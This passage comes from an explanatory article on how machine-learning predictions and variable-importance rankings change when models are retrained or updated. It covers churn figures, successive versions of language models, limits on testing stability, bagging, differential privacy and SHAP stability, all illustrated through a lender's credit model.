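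A quarterly update that replaces 1,000 loans amounts to 1,000 removals and 1,000 additions, so the limit on the expected change is 2,000 times the limit for a single removal, or 0.2. The actual change would usually be much smaller because many of the effects cancel out, but stability under single removals does not guarantee this. The calculation also assumes that the new loans come from the same population as the old ones, which would be false in a recession.

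### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many different models can fit one dataset about equally well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is at most a chosen amount above that of a baseline model.

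Underspecification is one explanation for why this set can be large. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) credit this explanation to D'Amour and colleagues in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when its data and accuracy target don't determine which of several models to choose. In the lender's records, people with heavy debts also tend to miss payments. One network may therefore rely mostly on debts and another on missed payments, so the ranking of important variables can change even though both networks misclassify 240 of the 2,000 held-out loans.

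Two such models can disagree on many cases. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. Only 1% of predictions change if the new model is right wherever the old one was, but 19% change if the two never err on the same case. By the same reasoning, the lender's two networks could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 480 of the held-out loans.

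*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, across eight datasets, between 4% and 53% of individuals received conflicting predictions from models whose error was within one percentage point of the baseline. In the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict whether criminal defendants will be arrested again, the share was 44%. But this counts every defendant for whom at least one model's prediction differed from the baseline's. A single replacement model could change a little over 17% of the predictions, according to *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), and this figure is more relevant to an operator about to install one new model.

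Even 17% is a worst case, because an ordinary update involves no search for the model that disagrees most. Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated ordinary updates on data about income, credit and mortgages. They trained neural networks on half of the data and on 95% of it, and compared each with one trained on all of it. They also retrained on unchanged data and counted the people on whom any of the resulting models disagreed.

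| Dataset | Any disagreement among retrainings on the same data | Changed after large update (50% to 100%) | Changed after small update (95% to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

Accuracy stayed almost the same throughout. The researchers conclude that predictions are somewhat more sensitive to changes in the model than to changes in the data. Their figures for this network hardly support that, because the first column compares many models and the others compare only two. Even so, the large update changed more predictions in two of the three datasets.

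The study also found that 73% to 85% of the people whose predictions changed in the small update had already received different predictions across the retrainings. The lender could therefore retrain its spring model with several seeds before it has any summer data, and identify many of the applicants whose decisions are likely to change. For the large update, this method would have identified only 47% to 68% of the people whose predictions changed.

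Smaller datasets can produce far more changes. Prastalo and Jablonka trained small neural networks to classify molecules, for example by whether they are toxic, on nine datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. They drew random samples with replacement from each training set, trained a model on each sample and compared the models in pairs. On average, two models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Two samples share only about 40% of the original examples, so the training data changes more than in a typical quarterly update. Disagreement did not reliably fall with more data, and the largest dataset still had a rate of 15.2%.

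Changes of this kind can affect people through human decision-makers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective college. Researchers used the same procedure to train two admissions models, one on a single year of applicants and the other on two years. The second was only slightly more accurate, so they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each of nearly 20,000 applications.

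### Successive versions of language models

A new version of a language model usually differs from the old one in data, seed and design at once. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each pair, they counted the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

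| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

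These percentages are shares of the previously correct answers, not of all questions. In the first row, 365 of 1,245 correct answers on MMLU-Pro became wrong. Since accuracy rose by 2.1 points on 3,000 questions, about 428 wrong answers must have become right. In total, about 26% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Some of the correct answers lost on MMLU-Pro after an update were probably lucky guesses, which the new version may not repeat. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the old versions were right only 28% to 42% of the time. The lost answers were also concentrated among those in which the old version had low confidence. On programming tasks, the old version's confidence was a much weaker predictor of which solutions would stop working, and on one of the two tests it was almost useless. On that test, 10% to 25% of working solutions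 stopped working after an update, although each percentage is based on 10 to 17 failures.

Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate lasting changes from random variation. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of questions became reliably easier and 12.7% reliably harder. Randomly shuffling the version labels produced as many reliably harder questions as the real update did. Most of the changes are still too large to be noise, because for half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten rose or fell by at least nine.

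For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, which gained 1.6 points, Cacioli reports that 11.0% of questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated. These numbers are less reliable because the paper gives the total number of changed questions as 426 in some places and 591 in others. Llama 3.1 became worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, so a law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a weaker model for legal work.

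These comparisons were possible because anyone can download both versions. Customers of a commercial service often cannot tell when the model has changed. In the best-known early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, as Cacioli reports.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests.

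Outsiders can still detect some changes by repeating the same request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that asks for a single word or word fragment and records the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests the provider has changed something. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Outsiders cannot tell from such a shift whether answers became better or worse, or whether the provider retrained the model or only changed how it runs.

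The evidence that a model can change silently while keeping the same dated name is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same eight-run experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was exactly zero in every run in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros.

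### Why tests cannot certify stability

A lender could test whether its algorithm is stable by retraining it many times with one loan removed and certifying it if the scores barely moved. Kim and Barber proved that such a test has almost no power when data are limited and the lender makes no assumptions about the algorithm or the population.

Their result covers black-box tests, which may run the algorithm on any real or invented dataset but cannot examine its code. A valid test must work for every algorithm and every population, which means that it certifies an unstable algorithm with probability at most α. Let N be the number of loans available, and let δ* be the true probability that removing one of n training loans moves a score by more than ε. If all the lender's records include outcomes, the probability that a valid test certifies a stable algorithm is at most about

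α × ( (1 − δ*) / (1 − δ) )^(N/n).

The lender has 12,000 loans and trains on 10,000. With α at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, even a perfectly stable algorithm, for which δ* is zero, would pass the test at most 0.05 × (1/0.9)^1.2, or about 5.7%, of the time. A test that ignored the data and certified 5% of algorithms at random would be almost as good. To certify a perfectly stable algorithm 80% of the time, the lender would need at least 263,000 loans.

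The proof starts from a stable algorithm A and constructs an unstable near-copy, A′. The construction uses an income that the test never feeds to A, say £48,317.29. A′ behaves exactly like A unless a training set of 10,000 loans contains that income, in which case it returns a model whose scores are far from those of the model it would return with one loan fewer. In a population just like the real one, except that about one borrower in 95,000 has this income, a set of 10,000 loans will include such a borrower about 10% of the time, which makes A′ too unstable to be certified.

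However, the lender's 12,000 loans will include no such borrower about 88% of the time, and the test then gives the same results for A′ as for A. If the test certifies A with probability q, it wrongly certifies A′ with probability at least 0.88q. A valid test keeps that probability below 0.05, so q cannot exceed 0.057.

This argument needs a value that the test never tries. Such a value always exists when the data can take infinitely many values, but yes-or-no outcomes and categories leave fewer possibilities. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, therefore extended the result to data with finitely many possible values and to tests with limited computing. If a test can feed the algorithm at most B loans in total, counting repeats, a similar limit applies with B/n in place of N/n. With enough computing for 20 full training runs, the lender would have at most about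 a 41% chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm, however many loans it had.

They conclude that exhaustive search is essentially the only valid method when data are scarce. The lender could easily try both possible outcomes of a loan, but never every combination of income, debts, employment, missed payments and postcode. Since this part of the limit depends on the number of applicant records, a large file of past applications would relax it, even if their outcomes were unknown.

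These theorems do not imply that neural networks are unstable. They also do not rule out proofs based on how an algorithm works, like the calculation for the 50 most similar borrowers. Tests at smaller sample sizes are still possible too. The lender could divide its 12,000 loans into 30 groups of 400 and test stability at roughly that size, although the result might not hold for 10,000 loans.

The lender can also measure how many decisions changed this quarter by running f₁ and f₂ on the same held-out loans. The limit applies only to the broader claim that A would behave similarly on other datasets. Luo and Barber proved a comparable limit for algorithm risk, the average error of the models that A would produce from fresh data. Their work leaves open whether Bousquet and Elisseeff's loss-based stability is equally hard to test. Kim and Barber suggest that a weaker property, stability when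 one example is added to the data already collected, may be easier to verify.

### Procedures that are stable by design

Bagging avoids the testing problem because its stability follows from the way it combines models. In one version, the lender trains many networks, each on a random half of its loans, and averages their scores. Let F be the average score of an applicant over all possible halves, and F₍₋ᵢ₎ the average over the halves that leave out loan i. Since each loan is in half of them,

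F − F₍₋ᵢ₎ = ½ × (average score with loan i − average score without it).

For a single loan to have a large effect, it must shift the score consistently, whichever other loans are in the sample. Only a few loans can do this at once, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and their variance is therefore at most ¼. If each sample contains a share p of the n loans, this reasoning gives

average of (F − F₍₋ᵢ₎)² over all loans ≤ p / (4(1 − p)(n − 1)).

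For 10,000 loans and samples of half of them, the right-hand side is 0.000025, so the typical change is at most half a percentage point. At most 100 of the 10,000 loans could each move a given applicant's score by five percentage points or more. These limits hold for any dataset and any base algorithm with scores between 0 and 1, including the near-copy A′ from the proof.

The guarantee covers only the average loan, so a few loans may still have a large influence. It also covers scores, not decisions, so an applicant close to the lender's threshold of 0.20 can still go from acceptance to refusal. It assumes an average over all possible samples, but with a finite number of networks, the choice of samples adds random error with a standard deviation of up to 0.05 for 100 networks and 0.005 for 10,000. Training on half the loans can also make each network less accurate, a loss of statistical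 efficiency that Luo and Barber mention as a drawback of subsampling.

Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks, each trained on a different sample drawn with replacement, a method called bagging. This reduced the number of predictions that changed after retraining by 40% to 54% in all nine chemistry datasets. Accuracy did not fall, but the method needed five times the computing. Averaging five networks that differed only in their random starting weights had no consistent effect, so the choice of training examples was an important source of the changes. Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks together with a penalty for disagreement. This took the same computing as bagging with two networks and removed a further 45% of the changes in the median dataset.

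Differentially private training gives a guarantee for every loan instead of the average one. Its original purpose is privacy: someone who sees the model should learn almost nothing about whether a particular person's loan was in the data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one loan, and any set M of possible models, it requires that

P( A(D, s) ∈ M ) ≤ eᵃ × P( A(D′, s) ∈ M ).

The probabilities are over the random seed s, and a is the privacy parameter, which most papers write as ε. A common variant adds a very small constant to the right-hand side. Developers train a neural network this way by capping the size of each loan's gradient and adding random noise to each batch's total to mask the effect of any one loan.

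Suppose that, over many seeds, training on D leads to a refusal for a particular applicant 40% of the time. If a is 0.1, changing one loan would leave this probability between 36% and 44%. If a is 1, the range would be 15% to 78%.

Smaller values of a therefore give better protection, but they require more noise, which lowers accuracy. The noise can also make two runs on identical data disagree more often about individual decisions. The guarantee allows this because it limits probabilities over all seeds, not the difference between any particular pair of models. The guarantee also weakens as more loans change. After the lender replaces 1,000 loans, a value of 0.1 grows to 100, and a factor of e¹⁰⁰ is too large to be a useful limit.

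An operator who mainly wants fewer predictions to change between versions can use distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the recorded outcomes and partly from the old model's predictions. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on the number of changed predictions. However, the new model may also copy the old one's mistakes.

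Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the cases the new one is most likely to get wrong. In three of their comparisons, Sheng and Lu sent the old model 10% of the questions, chosen by how much the two versions' predictions differed. This recovered 27% to 31% of the lost answers but also gave up correct answers from the new model. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one comparison, by 1.8 points.

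## What can be said about the influence of input variables

When the lender states that missed payments affect its scores more than income does, it is comparing variable importances, which measure how much a model or a learning algorithm relies on each input. Several such measures exist, and they can disagree about the same model, partly because they describe different things. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for calculating these measures, distinguishes three targets of measurement. An input's importance to a fitted model concerns how that model, here f₁, uses it. Its importance to the learning algorithm concerns the models that A tends to produce from datasets of a given size. Its importance in the population concerns the best possible prediction rule. Nobody can observe that rule, so analysts approximate it with the strongest model they can build.

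### Shuffling one input

To calculate permutation importance, the lender first records the average loss of f₁ on its 2,000 held-out loans. It then shuffles the column of missed payments, so that each borrower gets another borrower's number while all other data stay in place, and measures the loss again. The importance of input j is the increase:

importance of j = E ℓ(f(X with input j shuffled), Y) − E ℓ(f(X), Y).

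If shuffling missed payments raises the number of loans f₁ misclassifies from 240 to 400 out of 2,000, the importance of missed payments is 160/2,000, or 0.08. If shuffling incomes raises the number from 240 to 300, the importance of income is 0.03. Analysts repeat each shuffle several times and average the results, because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. The calculation takes little computation because it requires no retraining, but the results describe only f₁.

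A partial dependence plot shows whether more missed payments raise or lower the score, which permutation importance does not show. To make one, analysts set missed payments to 0 for all 2,000 borrowers and average the scores, then do the same for 1, 2 and so on, and plot the averages.

Both methods can create borrowers who could hardly exist, such as someone with an income of £15,000 and debts of £400,000. The training loans included nobody like this, so training never corrected the network's scores for such people. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that these methods give significant weight to such predictions and can mislead when inputs depend on each other. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), permutation importance therefore needs the additional assumption that the population could produce the shuffled cases.

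Conditional permutation importance avoids the problem by drawing each replacement value from borrowers whose other data are similar. It measures the information an input adds to the other inputs, which is usually less than the input carries on its own.

### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.99, and that the outcome is y = x₁ + noise. One model predicts f = x₁ and another predicts g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The expected squared error of g is only 0.005 higher than that of f, so the difference would rarely be detectable on a test set.

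Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an unrelated value x₁*, which adds x₁ − x₁* to the error of f. The difference between two independent variables with a variance of 1 has a variance of 2, so the importance of x₁ is 2. The importance of x₂ is 0 because f ignores it. In g, shuffling x₁ affects only half of the prediction, so the added error is about 0.5(x₁ − x₁*). Its variance is 0.25 × 2, so x₁ has an importance of 0.5, as does x₂. The importances therefore differ greatly between the two models, although their predictions are almost identical.

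If the analyst shuffles both columns together, keeping each pair intact, the loss rises by about 2 for either model. So if debts and missed payments overlap heavily in the lender's data, their importance as a group is more reliable than their separate importances.

### Leaving an input out and refitting

Another measure compares f₁ with a model that the same learning algorithm produces without input j, written f₍₋ⱼ₎:

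importance of j = E ℓ(f₍₋ⱼ₎(X), Y) − E ℓ(f(X), Y).

If a network trained without missed payments makes 250 errors instead of 240, the importance of missed payments is 0.005. This is far below the 0.08 from shuffling, because the new network can use debts instead. In the two-input example, refitting without x₁ raises the squared error by 0.02, and refitting without x₂ does not raise it at all. Both inputs look unimportant, although a model with neither could predict nothing.

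This measure can help the lender decide whether it could stop collecting a variable. It describes the learning algorithm, so *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls a measure of this kind "algorithm reliance". The measure reveals little about f₁, which may depend heavily on an input that another network could do without. Ten extra errors could be due to the random seed, so the lender would need to train both versions several times.

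### Sharing the credit

Shapley-based importance, which comes from game theory, divides the credit between overlapping inputs. Let v(S) be the reduction in loss when a model knows only the inputs in the set S, compared with a constant prediction. An input's importance is its average contribution over all the orders in which the model could learn the inputs. With two inputs there are two orders:

importance of x₁ = ½ v({x₁}) + ½ [v({x₁, x₂}) − v({x₂})].

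The lender's five inputs have 32 subsets. A model with 47 inputs has about 140 trillion, so software samples random orders instead.

The result depends on how analysts fill in the unknown inputs. The marginal version averages over values from the whole population. Fixing x₂ alone then does not change f's average output, so v({x₂}) is 0 and the importances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional version averages over values that are plausible given the known inputs. Since x₂ nearly determines x₁, v({x₂}) is 0.98 and the importances are 0.51 and 0.49. x₂ gets almost half the importance although f never uses it, so the lender could not use this version to show that f₁ ignores postcodes.

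The table gives the importances of x₁ and x₂ under each measure, rounded to one decimal.

| Measure | What it describes | f = x₁ | g = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Fitted model | 2.0 and 0.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | Fitted model, given the other inputs | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Leaving out and refitting | Learning algorithm | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
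| Shapley, marginal | Fitted model | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley, conditional | Fitted model and population together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The popular SHAP method divides up a single prediction in a similar way. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many people to measure each variable's overall importance in units of the model's output instead of the loss.

### Influence on decisions instead of errors

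Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, let the analyst choose what the influence is on. The analyst picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of young applicants whom the lender refuses. The influence of input i is

influence of i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i replaced by a random draw).

Their example is a moving company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift weights, which are strongly correlated. The model approves 20% of women. Replacing these women's gender with random values leaves this share unchanged, whereas replacing their lifting ability raises it, so the model uses lifting ability and not gender. The correlation between gender and hiring alone would not have shown this.

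The method requires only running f₁ on chosen inputs, so it describes the fitted model. Because it doesn't need outcomes, the lender could apply it to this week's applicants, whereas permutation importance requires loans that have already ended.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that f₁ has picked up a chance pattern and adds 0.05 to the score when an application's reference number is odd and subtracts 0.05 when it is even. With squared error as the loss, the permutation importance of the reference number is zero, because shuffling replaces one adjustment unrelated to the outcome with another. But the reference number decides whether an applicant is accepted or refused if their score would otherwise lie between 0.15 and 0.25. If Q is the share of applicants who keep their original decision, it detects this influence, because drawing the reference number at random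 reverses about half of these decisions.

Datta and colleagues also measure the joint influence of several inputs. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a low income or many missed payments, and 80% of applicants pass each test independently. An applicant who fails both tests would still be refused if only one input changed. Redrawing both inputs would get that applicant accepted 64% of the time, and the Shapley formula would credit each input with 32 percentage points.

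### From one model to many

A decision tree may never split on a certain input, giving it an importance of zero, while a tree trained on a slightly different sample may use it. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, use this example to show why we can learn little about the learning algorithm from importance in one model. Their "learner" version of permutation importance retrains the model on many resampled datasets, measures importance each time on the cases left out of training, and averages the results.

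This average can still differ from the importance in the population. Suppose a learning algorithm returns f = x₁ in half of its runs and g in the other half. The average importances are 1.25 and 0.25. The best possible rule in this population is x₁, with importances of 2 and 0. Retraining more often would not remove this gap, which statisticians call bias. The variation from run to run is the variance, and an interval calculated from one model leaves it out. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that such intervals understate the uncertainty about the population.

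Molnar and colleagues also correct for the overlap between resampled datasets. Suppose the lender splits its 12,000 loans at random 15 times into 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, and S² is the variance of the 15 importances. The usual formula gives S²/15 as the variance of their mean. But any two training sets share over 80% of their loans, so the results vary less than they would with fresh data. The corrected variance is

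S² × (1/15 + 2,000/10,000),

which is four times as large and makes the confidence interval twice as wide. The second term remains however often the lender retrains, so retraining cannot fully replace new loans.

A small importance may also be due to chance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a check in which analysts repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and record the importances. If income often has an importance of 0.03 when the outcomes are shuffled, the lender should not report that figure as a finding.

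### Why no ranking can do everything

A regulator might want a list of inputs that is true of the current model, survives retraining and puts every input in order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can do all of this under a condition that often holds for correlated inputs. They define three properties:

- a ranking is faithful to a model if it places input j above input k whenever j has the higher importance in that model;
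- it is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce;
- it is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order.

Their condition is that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first matters more and another in which the second does. Suppose debts matter more than missed payments in f₁ and less in f₂. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say debts. If it is stable, it also puts debts first for f₂, and so it is not faithful to f₂.

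The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The theorem's relevance depends on whether the condition holds. They derive the condition for cases where the inputs play symmetric roles in the population and the learning algorithm has no built-in preference between them. Correlation between inputs is not enough to make it hold. In their simulations, two inputs with equal effects changed order in roughly half of the comparisons between models, at correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, while inputs with unequal effects never changed order, even at 0.95. The theorem is therefore most relevant to inputs of similar importance, whose order may not matter much unless the lender has to name a single main factor.

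Such cases are common in real data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 68% of the datasets they found pairs of inputs whose order reversed in more than 10% of the models. The problem was worse for neural networks, with 380 of the 435 possible pairs unstable across 20 networks with 30 inputs. Repeating the approximate SHAP calculation on unchanged models made only 47 pairs unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

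They also simulated repeated retraining. Starting from a synthetic dataset with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs, they added 5% noise in each of 50 rounds and retrained the model each time. The rank correlation with the original order fell from 1.0 to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. They attribute the recovery to the noise reaching a plateau, though chance could also explain it. For a lender that retrains quarterly, round 10 would come after 2.5 years. But the lender replaces old loans with new ones instead of adding noise to the same records, so its rankings may well change more slowly.

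### Explanations on real data

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found much less decay in fraud detection. Ozechi trained a model to spot unusual card transactions on the earliest 60% of a dataset and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. More than half of the 376 inputs had shifted by the first period, but Ozechi detected no change in how the inputs related to fraud. Ozechi then retrained the model on all the data up to each period to test whether the old model's explanations still applied. The test took the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest for a transaction, replaced them with typical values, and measured how much the new model's score changed.

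Old explanations produced 72% to 77% as much change as fresh ones, and about 14 to 16 times as much as five random inputs. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not grow over the four periods. This result does not contradict the simulation by Caraker and colleagues, because the fraud test ignores the order within the top five inputs, so two near-copies can swap places there without affecting it. Ozechi studied only one dataset and one type of model, which flags unusual transactions without learning from fraud labels. In a recession, the relationship between the lender's inputs and defaults would probably change too, and old explanations could lose more of their value.

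Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared SHAP rankings across 20 replications, each with a new random split of 5,964 medical shipments. The models used 47 inputs to predict whether a shipment went by air or by surface transport. They measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, and 0.76 for a random forest. For a neural network it averaged only 0.38, so two lists typically shared fewer than three of the five inputs.

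The average overlap between lists from different types of model was 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The rankings were nevertheless fairly faithful to the individual models. Replacing a model's top five inputs with their averages shifted its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random inputs. The lists differed largely because the models actually used different inputs.

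Rankings can also be almost perfectly stable. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used gradient boosting to predict whether students would answer their next exercise correctly. The models had 13 inputs, such as past accuracy and response time, and the two datasets contained about 2.6 million and 241,000 answers. Rank correlations across different splits, seeds and ways of calculating SHAP values were between 0.989 and 1.000, even though some inputs were highly correlated. Having few inputs and plenty of data probably helped.

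The same study shows why stable explanations can still be wrong. One of the original datasets contained 176,103 duplicate rows, which gave the model access to the answers it was supposed to predict. Removing them lowered its accuracy and changed the explanation results. Retraining with new seeds would not have exposed this mistake, because every model trained on the same faulty records. In another case, an encoding error inflated the importance of skill difficulty to 36% of total SHAP importance. The researchers caught it when they removed the top-ranked inputs, retrained the model and got an implausible result.

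### Training choices that keep explanations steady

The lender can also influence how much its explanations change. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied explanations based on gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the score. They proved a limit on how far the network's weights move when developers continue training it on changed data:

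‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C.

Here d is the distance between the old and new datasets, L is the old model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and quadrupling γ halves the first term. The proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which is unrealistic for neural networks, but experiments confirmed the direction of the effect.

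In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on older data about life expectancy in different countries, then retrained it from scratch on a larger, newer dataset. The average change in the gradients was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay at γ = 0.001 and 0.003 at γ = 0.01. Part of this fall may reflect smaller gradients overall, since weight decay makes the whole network less responsive. However, weight decay also improved the agreement between top-five lists, which does not depend on the overall size of the gradients.

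Smoother activation functions (the formulas that units apply to their inputs) also helped, as did lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer rounds of training. Continuing to train the old network kept its weights closer to their previous values than starting again did. The explanation method also mattered. On loan applications with a little added noise, SHAP gave the same top five inputs, with the same directions of influence, before and after retraining for only 9% of applicants. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an application, did so for 90%. These retraining experiments reused the same random starting weights, so an operator that also changes the seed should expect less agreement.

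### Ranges, distributions and ties

Fisher and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest importance an input has among all models that predict about as well as the best one. They call this range model class reliance. In the two-input example, models of the form (1 − b)x₁ + bx₂ have a squared error at most 0.02 above the minimum as long as b is between −1 and 1. Across these models, the permutation importance of x₁ ranges from 0 to about 8, and that of x₂ from 0 to about 2. The highest value for x₁ comes from the odd but accurate model 2x₁ − x₂.

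Neither input is indispensable, because both ranges include zero. But if the analyst shuffles the two together, their joint importance is between 1.98 and 2.02 in all of these models. The lender could make a similarly strong statement if the range for missed payments started well above zero, because every accurate model of that type would then rely on them.

Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, found that the range itself was unstable across resampled data, and proposed a distribution of importances instead. For each resampled dataset, the analyst finds all the good models and calculates what share of them give an input an importance below 0.01, below 0.02 and so on. Averaging these shares over the datasets gives the distribution. The lender could then report that the importance of missed payments is between 0.05 and 0.10 in 90% of good models, on average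 across the datasets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach because researchers who each rely on a single model can draw different conclusions from the same data. Finding every good model is feasible for small decision trees but not for neural networks, for which the lender would have to use a sample of retrained models.

Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. They average the SHAP importances of at least 25 independently trained models and report a tie when the difference in importance between two inputs is too small relative to its variation across models. By their formula, averaging 2.71σ²/Δ² models gives about a 95% chance of ranking the two inputs correctly, where Δ is the true difference and σ is its standard deviation across models. When Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough, but when it is a tenth of σ, the lender would need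 271. If two inputs are equally important, averaging more models would not settle their order.

A report that debts and missed payments are equally the most important inputs would describe the lender's learning algorithm but might be wrong about f₁, which could rely almost entirely on debts. A regulator investigating decisions that f₁ has already made needs the importances for f₁, even if they will change next quarter. The lender could reduce the difference between the algorithm's importances and those of the deployed model by deploying an average of many networks, as in bagging, and measuring the importances of this combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* also favours combining models over averaging their explanations. The two approaches give different numbers. If one model predicts x₁ and another predicts x₂, their permutation importances average 1 for each input, but the average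 of the two models has an importance of 0.5 for each.

### Cause and justification

None of these measures shows what causes people to repay. If postcode has a high importance, the lender cannot conclude that moving house would make a borrower more reliable. Datta and colleagues call their measures causal, but they measure an input's effect on the model's output, not on the world. Balfaqih and Arief make no causal claim about their freight results, though the pattern is plausible. Shipments to Zambia and Zimbabwe leaned towards surface transport and those to Nigeria towards air, which may reflect road corridors and port congestion. Padi and colleagues used past events to predict later answers, but note that coming first does not establish causation.

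A variable's influence also does not determine whether using it is justified. The moving company may be able to defend a model that relies on lifting ability as a business necessity, while the same influence for gender would suggest discrimination. The justification has to come from the demands of the job and the law. Zero influence is not a complete defence either. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, points out that systems can infer information they do not receive directly, for example when a postcode stands in for race. It therefore treats which factors were influential and what those factors mean as separate questions.

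### Pixels and words

The influence of an input is harder to interpret when the inputs are pixels. The same pixel may show part of a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so its average importance across photographs means little. Shuffling a single pixel's values would also barely change the predictions, because its neighbours contain almost the same information. Researchers therefore usually mark the influential areas of one image at a time.

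These maps are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. One test removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every image and retrains the network, on the assumption that accuracy should fall sharply if the method is good. Many popular methods appeared no better than random on this test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test is misleading because it removes the pixels that count most strongly for the correct answer but leaves those that count against it. These can still reveal the outline of the object, and the retrained network learns to use what remains. Cai and colleagues propose keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and testing how well the network performs with them.

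Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their importance also depends on context. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient boosting models on newsgroup posts, with word frequencies as inputs. The most influential word was unstable for 60% of the posts, and the top three were unstable for 91%. Yet the average rank correlation between the models was 0.905, because they ranked most of the vocabulary similarly. A high overall correlation can therefore hide differences in the few words that an explanation would mention.

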